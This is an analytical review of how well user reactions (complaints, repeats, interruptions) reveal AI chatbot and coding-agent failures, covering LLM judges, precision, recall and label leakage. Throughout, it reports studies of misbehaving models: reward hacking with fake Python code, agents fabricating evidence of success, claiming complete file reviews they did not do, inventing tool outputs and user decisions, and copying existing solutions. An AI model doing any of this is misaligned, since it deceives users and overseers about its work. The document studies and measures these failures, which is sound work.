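*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and found that random errors mostly just slow learning. In one experiment, a model trained with wrong rewards on 40% of the questions still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of math problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

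Systematic errors can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker also rewarded any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The model had learned to write imitation Python code and make up the result. When "Certainly" was the rewarded word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the model could switch to another.

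Users don't all make the same mistakes, but some of their errors lean in the same direction. Some users praised chatbots for breaking safety rules, and *WildReward* (2026) describes others who complain when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Both errors reward a model for doing whatever it is told, so ten times as much of this feedback would only reinforce that behavior. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the similar point that more data alone does not reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias that annotators share.

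Search engine clicks have a similar bias, since people click more on results near the top. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes a correction that estimates how likely users are to look at each position and divides each click by that probability. If one user in five looks at the tenth result, a click there counts five times. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers moved randomly chosen results to the top and measured how the clicks changed. The method substantially improved the results of a working search engine.

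A similar correction would work in the earlier example of two ways to repair bugs, in which users noticed all 10 defects from one and only 5 of the 20 from the other. A developer who knew those rates could count each complaint about the worse method four times and get the correct totals, 10 and 20. But if users never notice some kind of defect, there are no complaints to multiply. And to learn the rates, someone has to read sessions that no signal has flagged.

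## The view that most failures leave no trace in user behavior

A silent failure is one that the user doesn't visibly react to. If most failures are silent, the sessions identified through user reactions are an unrepresentative minority of failed sessions, and a model trained on those reactions learns little from the rest. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call such failures invisible and estimate that they make up 79% of failures in a large set of ChatGPT conversations. Both are affiliated with Bigspin AI, a company that works on this problem, so they have an interest in a high figure. They have released their data and code, so others can check the estimate.

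### What an LLM judge found in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof drew a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out explicit and adversarial ones and those in which the chatbot refused at once. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the chatbot was mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, to judge whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

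The judge found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and divided these into three groups:

- **Visible (12%):** the user corrected the chatbot, repeated the request, complained or otherwise responded to the problem.
- **Invisible (79%):** the user didn't catch the failure or didn't react to it, and may even have said thank you.
- **Mixed (9%):** the user reacted to one problem and missed another.

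Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that looks for complaints and corrections would catch 12% of failures. A fairer figure is 21%, because the system would also flag the mixed conversations, although a developer would then have to read on to find the problem the user missed. About four in five failed conversations would still go unflagged.

The judge also sorted the invisible failures into types, and a conversation could belong to several. Each of the three most common types outnumbers all the visible failures combined. The examples here are invented.

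- **Walkaway:** the conversation ends with the request unmet and no complaint. A user asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up only the visible rows, gets one that adds up all of them, and never writes again.
- **Silent mismatch:** the chatbot does a competent job of something the user didn't want, and neither side points it out. A user asks for a poem for a colleague's retirement party, hoping for jokes, and gets a solemn meditation on time.
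- **Confidence trap:** the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. A tenant asks which court ruling protects them from eviction, gets an invented case with a plausible name and date, and thanks the chatbot.

The tenant believes the answer, while the spreadsheet user may have seen right away that the formula was wrong and not bothered to say so. An easier way to complain might prompt the spreadsheet user to report the error, but the tenant wouldn't use it because they don't know the answer is wrong.

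### How much of the 79% comes from the choice of data

In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message. A user who never writes again can't correct anything, so a failure there is invisible almost by definition. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%.

The argument that short conversations matter because there are so many of them holds for anyone who runs a chatbot. A developer whose users mostly leave after one reply gets no signal from those users. But the median Copilot session had three turns, so for agents 50% is a better starting point than 79%.

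The walkaway category is less reliable than its frequency suggests, because the judge counts a user's silence as evidence of failure. Its instructions are to look for an unmet goal, an incomplete final reply and no further message from the user. But people also stop writing when they have what they came for. A satisfied user and a disappointed one can leave identical records, in which case the label depends entirely on how the judge rates the last reply.

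Potts and Sudhof also checked whether their findings apply only to old models. They gave 2,000 of the single-turn prompts to four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The judge found failures in 41.7% of the original replies and in under 10% of the new ones. But some faults became more common. For example, the models that tagged the replies marked 27.9% of Sonnet's as giving more than the user had asked for, up from 17.2% of the originals.

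The drop in failures suggests that the models improved, although some of the replies Opus 4.6 judged were its own. The finding that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible is much weaker evidence, because no user saw the new replies and so nobody could have reacted to them.

The 41.7% rate is also hard to reconcile with the main study's overall rate of 63%. If 41.7% of all the single-turn conversations failed, the overall rate could reach 63% only if about 98% of the longer ones failed too. Unless the 2,000 prompts were unrepresentative, the judge either marked nearly every long conversation as a failure or applied different standards in the two runs.

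Finally, the data come from chats, and Potts and Sudhof say their labels would need recalibrating for other settings, such as multi-agent systems. Among the ten most common subjects in their data, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. They attribute this to users' expertise and to code being easy to check. Users of coding agents may therefore notice a larger share of failures than people who use a chatbot to write poems.

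### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

The estimate also depends on whether the judge correctly identifies which conversations failed. Potts and Sudhof tested this by having GPT-5.4 label 10,000 of the conversations and comparing its labels with those of Opus 4.6. At first, both models read the conversations themselves and disagreed too often.

So Potts and Sudhof split the work into two stages. Three models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) first tagged each conversation using a list of 63 possible signs, such as "factual error", "intent missed" or "user expresses frustration". The two judges then read only a short summary of the tags, which noted where the models' tags differed. The table shows how often the judges gave the same answer, with agreement beyond chance in brackets (1 is perfect).

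| What both judges read | Did anything fail? | Was it a walkaway? |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 78% (0.42) | 49% (0.16) |
| The conversation and the summary | 88% (0.73) | 79% (0.59) |
| The summary alone | 93% (0.85) | 91% (0.81) |

Potts and Sudhof gave the judges only the summary because that produced the highest agreement. But two judges who read the same summary also inherit its mistakes. Suppose a user asks what year a treaty was signed and the chatbot answers correctly, but the summary wrongly lists a factual error that the user didn't challenge. Both judges will then report a confidence trap that didn't occur.

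Judges can even agree more often while being less accurate. If the summary is wrong on 20 of 100 conversations, two judges who always follow it agree on all 100, but each is right on only 80. Two judges who read the conversations themselves and each make 15 mistakes, on different conversations, agree on only 70, but each is right on 85.

The summaries probably contain many errors, since the models often disagreed about the tags. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.49 on factual errors, 0.55 on missed intent and 0.20 on whether the chatbot had made an unstated assumption. Pooling three models' tags may cancel out some of these errors, so part of the improvement in the table could be real. Measuring how much would require comparing the labels with the judgments of people who had researched the answers. Potts and Sudhof read samples of the conversations when they designed the labels, but the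 agreement they report is between the two models.

A judge can also err by missing failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave five models records of customer-service agents from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. When an agent closed with words such as "successfully" or "all set", the models rated the task as more likely complete, whether or not it was. Their best score for telling false successes from real ones was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. These models were older than Opus 4.6, but if Opus 4.6's summaries have the same weakness, there could be more silent failures than Potts and Sudhof counted.

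### Skilled users' failures are easier to see

Potts and Sudhof followed the first paper a month later with *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which examines who reacts to failures. They sampled about 1,000 WildChat conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate each user's skill with AI as high, moderate, low or minimal. They excluded 4,335 conversations that used variations of a single viral prompt for writing image descriptions and 1,654 that seemed to come from a bot in a game's chat group, which left 20,969 conversations.

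The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. Together, these percentages give the following approximate counts, with the remaining failures mixed.

| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64 | 24 |
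| Visible failures | 38 | 3 |
| Invisible failures | 14 | 21 |

The most skilled users had failures 2.7 times as often as the least skilled but produced about 13 times as many visible ones. This is partly because they set harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. In 93% of their conversations, they also refined the request and questioned the output as they went, which the least skilled users did in under 1% of theirs.

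In a statistical model that controlled for task difficulty, conversation length and subject, higher skill was still associated with more success and more visible failures. But failures on complex tasks were less likely to draw a reaction, which is a bad sign for agents, since people use them for complex tasks.

However, the link between skill and visible failure is partly built into the method. Sonnet 4.5 rated users' skill from the same conversations in which the other models looked for reactions to failure. Repeatedly refining a request counted as a sign of skill, and passive acceptance counted against it. When a user corrects the chatbot, the same message is therefore likely to raise the user's skill rating and make the failure visible. Testing users' skill separately before the conversation would avoid this problem.

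Users differ greatly in how often they react, so the rate of complaints changes when the mix of users changes. For monitoring, it hardly matters whether the difference comes from skill or outspokenness. Suppose 20% of a product's conversations come from users like the most skilled group and 80% from users like the least skilled. By the figures above, there would be about 10 visible failures per 100 conversations. If the product then becomes popular with beginners and the skilled share drops to 5%, there would be fewer than 5 visible failures per 100.

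Complaints would fall by more than half with no change to the model. Total failures would also fall, from 32 to 26 per 100 conversations, because beginners ask for easier things, but invisible failures would rise slightly, from 19 to 20. A developer who had released an update that month might well credit the update with the fall in complaints.

This kind of shift happened in WildChat, where the share of users with minimal skill grew over time while the share of highly skilled users stayed very low. To compare two months fairly, a developer would have to compare similar users on similar tasks, or run an A/B test. Interruption rates also vary with users' experience, so comparing them requires the same care.

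### When an agent reports a success it did not achieve

Unlike a chatbot's output, which all appears on the screen, an agent's work may be spread over files and databases, and the user may know of it only through the agent's final message. If the agent falsely reports success in that message, the user has no obvious reason to complain.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined how coding agents fail when they work through a command line. They analyzed 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check the final state of a computer. The runs covered seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three agent programs. In total, 1,184 runs failed. A language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run before deciding the final labels.

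In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed a result or a finished task and backed the claim with fake evidence. The fabrication rarely caused the failure. In 84% of cases, it began at or after the point from which the run never recovered, so Zhao and colleagues read it as a response to a task that had already gone wrong.

No users took part, so the 26% isn't a rate of silent failures. A real user might have run the program and seen at once that it didn't work. Advani's results suggest that such checks make false claims of success much less common. The agent claimed success in 45–48% of the failed airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench, but in only 3% of the failed phone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. Phone support differs from flight booking in other ways, and Advani says that it would take more such settings to establish the cause.

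More recent models also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and to report what they had covered. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full, but in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unopened. A file counted as opened even if the agent saw only a single distinctive line of it.

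Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader. In 52.8% the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in most of the others it didn't mention that it had left files unread. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Some false reports start with a tool that fails without an error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after 10–25% of these failures, depending on the prompt, agents gave a value the tool had never returned or made up an excuse for not giving one. The most important factor was whether the tool's response declared the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report cut the dishonest answers about tenfold.

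Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which this kind of silent failure ruined the whole task. The agent had to build a website inside a project folder, and its second step was a command to enter the folder. The command failed but printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished work and failed because it was not in a project folder.

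### How often false reports occur in real sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce, an organization that studies AI behavior, used Claude Opus 5 to judge whether agents made false reports in SWE-chat sessions. A session counted as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or better tested than the record showed.

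The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions. It was severe in 1.8%, meaning the misreporting was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending untested code to a live service. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict before Transluce accepted it.

In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer to all sixteen. The agent made up a choice for each question, saved the list as the user's decisions and presented a summary. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" even though the link was on a page it couldn't open without logging in.

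Neither percentage is an estimate of silent failure. An agent that says "all tests pass" without running them has oversold its work even if the code is fine. Users also sometimes notice, as did the user with the sixteen invented decisions, who wrote back at once, confused about where the answers had come from. But Transluce had trouble judging some sessions from the users' reactions, because some sessions ended early and some users took back their complaints.

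The 1.8% and Zhao and colleagues' 26% are compatible because they are shares of different things. Zhao and colleagues counted fabrication only among failed runs, on a benchmark where two-thirds of the runs failed, while Transluce counted severe cases among all sessions, including those where everything went well. SWE-chat also leaves out sessions that never led to a commit, which may include some of the worst failures.

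The rate of overselling depends heavily on whose sessions are sampled. The same judge found overselling in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's staff, and severe cases in 0.1%. The staff may have set different tasks, used different models or given better instructions, but the data don't show which of these explains the difference.

Users catch some of the false reports that agents give about their own work. In Tang and colleagues' study, such reports were involved in 22.58% of the failures that programmers pushed back on, and that share grew over time. Agents may be misreporting more often relative to their other mistakes, or programmers may have learned to check. The study can't show how many false reports went unchallenged.

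### Work that nobody inspects and defects that surface later

Even an honest agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed, so only someone who inspects the work can catch it. Baumann and colleagues found that in most SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote either none of the code or all of it. When the agent writes all of it, the programmer can accept the result without reading the code, which they would have to understand if they were writing part of the feature themselves.

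Sometimes the inspection itself is the task. Someone who asks an agent to audit a billing service wants to avoid reading all the files. To discover that the agent skipped one, they would have to compare the files opened in its log with those in the folder. Such a user would learn about the planted defects in Smyth and colleagues' test only when something broke.

Watching an agent work is a limited safeguard because signs of failure often appear too late. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent typically made the decisive mistake at step 7, the run was beyond recovery by about step 12, and the first outward sign of trouble appeared around step 16. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of a run and judge whether it was already beyond recovery. When it said a run was, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when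 given just the task name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. A person might catch more, but few people read every step.

Other defects can't show up until someone uses the work. The customers of the online shop in the earlier example discovered the double charges after the programmer had accepted the fix, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for much longer in code the user has kept. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an agent may hand control back to the user only after it has completed actions with serious consequences. Its examples of AI failures include an A$440,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte, whose fabricated research and quotations came to light only after publication. By the time a late defect appears, a training loop that relies on users' quick reactions, as Composer's does, may already have rewarded the work that contained it.

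## How to test a signal against known failures

To find out what a signal is worth, a developer needs a set of sessions whose outcome is known from some other source. The test has four steps:

1. Define failure without mentioning the signal. "The invoice total is wrong" will do. "The user had to correct the agent" won't, because it makes every correction a failure by definition.
2. Separate the sessions that show the signal (the flagged ones) from those that don't, and draw a random sample from each group.
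3. Have someone label each sampled session as failed or successful without knowing which group it came from.
4. Weight the two samples back to their real proportions and calculate how well the signal did.

A signal's precision is the share of flagged sessions that failed, and its recall is the share of failed sessions that it flagged. Its lift is precision divided by the base rate, the share of all sessions that failed. A lift of 3 means a flagged session is three times as likely to be a failure as one picked at random.

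### Why someone has to read the unflagged sessions

Suppose an agent has 10,000 sessions, of which 20% fail, and that users complain in 30% of the failures and 5% of the successes.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| No complaint | 1,400 | 7,600 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Recall is 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. Lift is 60% divided by 20%, or 3.

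A developer who reads all 1,000 sessions with a complaint will find the 600 failures and can calculate precision correctly. But they can't calculate recall without knowing how many failures are in the other 9,000 sessions. Recall would be 100% if there were none and 11% if there were 5,000.

The developer reads 200 sessions from each group and finds about 120 failures among the flagged sessions and 31 among the unflagged ones. Within this sample, the signal caught 120 of 151 failures, or 79%. But each flagged session in the sample represents 5 sessions in the logs, and each unflagged one represents 45. With these weights, the logs contain an estimated 600 flagged failures and 1,395 unflagged ones, so recall is only 30%.

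In medicine this mistake is called verification bias, because doctors mostly verify the cases a test has already marked as suspicious. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan and find 50 cancers. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 with a normal scan and find 5. The scan seems to catch 91% of cancers, because it flagged 50 of the 55 found, but weighting the results to account for the patients who weren't biopsied lowers the estimate to 57%.

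Cronin and Vickers also show how fragile the weighted figure is. If the doctors had found 1 cancer among those 40 patients instead of 5, the estimate would have been 87%. The developer's estimate is fragile too, though less so. By chance, the count of 31 unflagged failures could easily have been 21 or 41, which would put recall anywhere from about 25% to 39%. Reading more flagged sessions would barely narrow that range, so any extra time should go to the unflagged ones.

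### What happens when failures become rarer

Now suppose the developer improves the agent until only 5% of sessions fail, and users complain at the same rates as before, in 150 of the 500 failures and 475 of the 9,500 successes. Precision drops from 60% to 24%, so about three in four flagged sessions are now false alarms, although the signal distinguishes failures from successes exactly as well as before. Lift rises from 3 to 4.8.

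The complaint rate falls from 10% to 6.25%, a drop of 37.5%, while failures fall by 75%. A team that tracked only complaints would see half of the improvement, because complaints in successful sessions make up most of the total and hardly change.

This is why a precision figure from one product is hard to apply to another. Precision also depends on how the researchers built the test set. If half the sessions in it were failures, the same signal would have a precision of 86%. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn about studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, because the researchers then set the base rate themselves. Such studies also tend to compare very sick people with very healthy ones, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Complaints would look too accurate in the same way if the test set contained only disastrous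 and flawless agent sessions.

Lift can also mislead if the signal marks hard tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares coding agents that all attempted the same 500 tasks. Earlier work had linked long runs to failure, but the direction of the link depended on whether the analysis controlled for the agent or for task difficulty. The fairest way to test whether a signal reflects poor performance by the agent, and not just a hard task, is to compare attempts at the same task.

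### Estimating the failure rate from the signal

Once a developer knows a signal's recall and its false-positive rate (the share of successful sessions that it flags), the signal can be used to estimate how many sessions fail. The observed rate is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

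true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, an observed rate of 10% gives a corrected rate of (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05), or 20%, and an observed rate of 6.25% gives 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, which make the same two kinds of mistake. The paper also shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when what it counts is rare and too low when it is common. For the complaints in the example, the change from too high to too low comes at a true failure rate of 6.7%.

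The correction magnifies errors in the observed rate because it divides by the gap between recall and the false-positive rate. With a gap of 25 percentage points, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of four points in the answer. If recall were 10%, the gap would be 5 points and the same error would become 20 points. If the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate, the estimate is negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out.

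If a signal never fires and its recall may be close to zero, its observed rate can't be corrected to estimate the number of failures, because almost any number could have gone undetected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch of tests, but human reviewers then confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

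A change in recall between versions is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. Suppose an update leaves the failure rate at 20% but makes the mistakes subtler, so that users complain about 15% of failures instead of 30%. The observed rate falls to 7%. A developer who still uses the old recall will calculate a failure rate of 8% and wrongly conclude that the agent has greatly improved.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of error in a real comparison. Two models answered biology questions, and an LLM judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both, the corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence. The safe course is to label new sessions after every major release. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content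 with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that these sessions have to be sampled and weighted in the same way as the traffic, since error rates from a few conveniently chosen cases may not apply to the rest.

### Where the labels can come from

The whole exercise depends on knowing which sessions failed, and each way of finding out has its own gaps.

| Source of labels | What it is good at | What it misses |
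|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Checking behavior cheaply, with no influence from the user's mood | Anything nobody wrote a test for, including unstated wishes |
| Later defects | Showing damage that nobody could see during the session | Defects that nobody finds or traces back to the session |
| Expert readers | Judging whether the work suits the request and the project | Errors that escape a tired or hurried reader, and most sessions, because reading is slow |
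| LLM judges | Reading every session | Whatever is missing from the text they are given, and errors they can't recognize |

Tests can pass bad work and fail good work. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that some tests for coding tasks were unrelated to the task description, and others required the agent to reproduce a typo. Some agents also cheat by looking up an existing solution, and runs in which they did so passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. For a developer with ordinary usage logs, the more basic problem is that most users don't write a test before asking for something.

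Records of later outcomes are scarce. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) draws on 151,837 segments of real work with coding agents. Only 6% had a record of whether the project accepted the resulting change, and 4% of whether the code survived. Both outcomes also depend partly on the user. Someone who complains about code is more likely to delete it, whether or not it was wrong, so survival is not an independent check on complaints.

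Experts also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two experts separately read 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed about, one reader had missed a real defect, so a single reader's labels would have made the agent look better than it was.

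One way to test an LLM judge is to plant errors, so the right answer is known. *EverydayBench* (2026) did this with the sources and facts in agents' work. Its judge caught 428 of 472 planted errors (90.7%), including 97.4% of citations swapped for ones from an unrelated subject and 85.8% of altered values. It also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered pieces (11.7%). These are good results, but if only 5% of sessions contained such errors, about seven in ten of the judge's flags would be false alarms. The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

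*EverydayBench* also compared the judge with people. When they scored whether the work matched its sources, two people agreed closely with each other (0.81 and 0.89 for the work of two different models), and the judge agreed with them somewhat less (0.67 to 0.72). When they scored the work against a list of quality criteria, the people agreed with each other only about as well as they agreed with the judge (0.57 and 0.64, against 0.61 to 0.70). A better judge can't fix the disagreement over quality, because people differ on what good work is.

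A judge also needs to see all of the work it is judging. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to check long reports by a business-analysis agent. To save money, they first gave it only the beginning and end of long answers, about 6% of the text of a typical report. Based on these excerpts, the judge found about 90% of reports free of contradictions. When it read 20 reports in full, only one passed.

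Sometimes the judge detects a problem, but nobody uses the information. In another set of 220 conversations with the ordering agent, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed every one. The developers had made the gate fail only on crashes and a few fixed checks, so the judge's notes had no effect. Anyone who used the gate's verdicts as labels would have concluded that the agent never failed.

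### When the judge counts the signal as the failure

Even a careful judge can spoil the test if it sees how the user reacted and treats that reaction as evidence of failure. This is called label leakage, and it makes the signal seem to predict failure better than it does. Pavlou and colleagues describe two medical versions. In one, the test under study is part of the diagnosis that researchers use to check it. In the other, the doctor who makes the diagnosis knows the test result and searches harder for disease when the result is positive.

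The effect can be large. Suppose a judge labels the 10,000 sessions in the example, marks every session with a complaint as a failure, and labels the rest correctly. Measured precision rises from 60% to 100% and measured recall from 30% to 42%, even though the signal hasn't changed.

The success ratings in SWE-chat carry this risk. Baumann and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session and rate it from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. Two people also rated 100 of the sessions, and a similar share, 88, averaged at least 50. The ratings are less dependable for individual sessions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.50 between the two people and 0.60 between Claude and the ratings they settled on.

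The problem is that Baumann and colleagues instructed the judge to weigh the end of the session heavily and to count an abrupt stop, repeated corrections and signs of frustration against the agent. They then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, which scored from 2 to 15. One of the most common patterns was a user who interrupted and ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. Some of those agents were surely doing badly. But a user who stops to go to a meeting leaves much the same transcript, which the judge was also instructed to mark down.

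Interruptions would predict failure if tested against these ratings, partly because the rating instructions guarantee that result. The human ratings don't resolve this problem, because people who read the full transcript also see how the user reacted. Baumann and colleagues recommend using the ratings to find sessions worth reviewing and advise against accepting them without checking.

The ratings are probably also too high overall, since SWE-chat lacks abandoned sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a zero.

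*UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience with AI assistants, deliberately uses user reactions as labels. It reports that reliable labels are lacking, and that a sample of 40,000 sessions contained only 65 explicit dislikes, compared with 10,337 repeated requests. It therefore uses rules based on what users did around a dislike to detect the same behavior elsewhere. Labels like these may help rank assistants by how users respond to them, but they can't show whether a repeated request means the assistant failed, because the benchmark assumes it does.

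To prevent leakage, a developer can cut off the transcript just before the user's reaction and have the reader inspect the work itself. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they removed the judge's scores and the gate's verdict from the conversations their two readers labeled. But the user's reaction may be the only evidence of what the user wanted. In Tang and colleagues' pagination case, a reader who never saw the programmer's objection might well have called the endlessly scrolling page a success. For such failures, the best label comes from asking the users, as Fox and colleagues did in 2005 when they had people rate their own web searches.

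### The few tests on agents

No published study of agents seems to combine real users, labels assigned without seeing those users' reactions, and a random sample of unflagged sessions. Chen and colleagues' study checked success independently, but language models played the customers. Its signals had a lift of about 1.4 for failed sessions, lower than the 1.9 from simply choosing long conversations.

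Ren and Ahn come closest to such a test with real users. Their business-analysis agent, SharpInsight, which their own team operates, handled 8,537 turns for 1,136 users. They counted a turn as failed if system records showed that the agent didn't deliver an answer properly. By that definition, 3.6% of turns failed. Users repeated their request in the next message after 51.5% of the failed turns and 12.6% of the successful ones.

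Most repeated requests have a cause other than this kind of failure, because the failure is rare. If 3.6% of the turns that had a next message failed, then 1,000 such turns would include about 19 repeats after a failure and 121 after a success. Repeats would follow 52% of failures (recall), but only about 13% of repeats would follow a failure (precision). That is still nearly 4 times the failure rate across all these turns (lift).

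Some of those 121 repeats probably followed bad work, because a wrong answer counted as a success if it was delivered. The rules also found only a third of the delivery problems that Opus 5.5 identified in a smaller sample. So 13% is the signal's precision only for delivery failures that the rules detected, and nobody has measured its precision for all failures, including wrong answers.

Ren and Ahn's data also show that a plausible signal can mislead. Users came back within a week after 79.1% of failures and 60.4% of successes, so a developer who took return visits as a sign of satisfaction would have rated the failed sessions higher. Many users seem to have come back after a failure to try again, since 38.6% of the sessions that followed a failed one repeated its request, compared with 6.4% of those that followed a successful one.

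Software has to detect a user's reaction before the reaction can count as evidence of failure, and detection has its own precision and recall. Ren and Ahn's rule for spotting repeated requests had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.46 when they checked it against a model's labels. On Chinese conversations from WildChat, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.21. Another of their rules searched for the Chinese word for "human", which is also the first half of the word for artificial intelligence, and 87% of its hits were about AI. The figures that Liu and colleagues reported for GPT-4o-mini, 61% and 36%, measure how well the model recognized feedback, not how often the feedback was deserved.

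*Wink*, a paper from Meta, has the largest body of data from a company's own coding agent. Meta had Claude Sonnet 4 search about 43,000 randomly chosen sessions for the types of failure it had found in sessions that users disliked. The model found at least one such failure in 29.2% of the sessions. Meta required a precision of at least 80% but doesn't report recall. If precision was exactly 80% and recall was 50%, the true rate would be about 47%, not counting types of failure that never appeared in a disliked session.

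Meta also built a system that watches the agent and sends it a correction when it goes wrong. In a 15-day A/B test, the system reduced engineer interventions per session by 4.2%. In a separate experiment, it reduced the share of checks that found misbehavior from 18.6% to 15.1%, a relative drop of 19%. The two experiments measured different things, but their results fit the earlier example, in which the signal fell much less than the failures because many reactions had nothing to do with failure. The results would also fit if the system mostly prevented mistakes that engineers ignored. To find out which explanation is right, Meta would have to match each engineer's interventions to the labels for the same session, but *Wink* reports only the totals.

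## Whether interrupting a running agent means that it failed

An interruption can suggest that something went wrong, since the user chose to stop the agent. But people also stop agents because they have seen enough, remembered something or changed their minds.

Users interrupt Claude Code by pressing Escape, which stops the current reply or tool call "so you can redirect" and keeps the work done so far, according to Anthropic's guide *Interactive mode*. So an interruption doesn't by itself reject that work. Pressing Escape twice opens a command that can restore the code to an earlier point. Restoring the code is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, but users can also use the command to summarize a long conversation.

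The transcript then records that the user interrupted the request, but not why. The user's next message often shows the reason, as when the SWE-chat user repeated the README request word for word. If the session ends there, or the log omits message text, an analyst has little evidence of the reason. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyzes Claude Code logs from Jellyfish's customers, acknowledges that its data can't distinguish a person who interrupted a run from one who gave the agent more context.

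The word "interrupted" in a log doesn't always mean that a user stopped the agent. In Genkit, a toolkit for building agents, a turn ends as "interrupted" when the agent pauses to ask a person something, for instance before it runs a command that could modify files (Genkit documentation, *Agent interrupts*). An analyst who searched two products' logs for that word could count these pauses together with cases where users stopped the agent.

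### What Claude found in 500,000 interruptions

The largest study of why users interrupt is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines the company's own product. Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, along with the rest of each session, and group similar reasons. The last column of the table is an interpretation and not part of Anthropic's results.

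| Reason for interrupting | Share | Did the agent fail? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Possibly |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Probably |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% | No |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |
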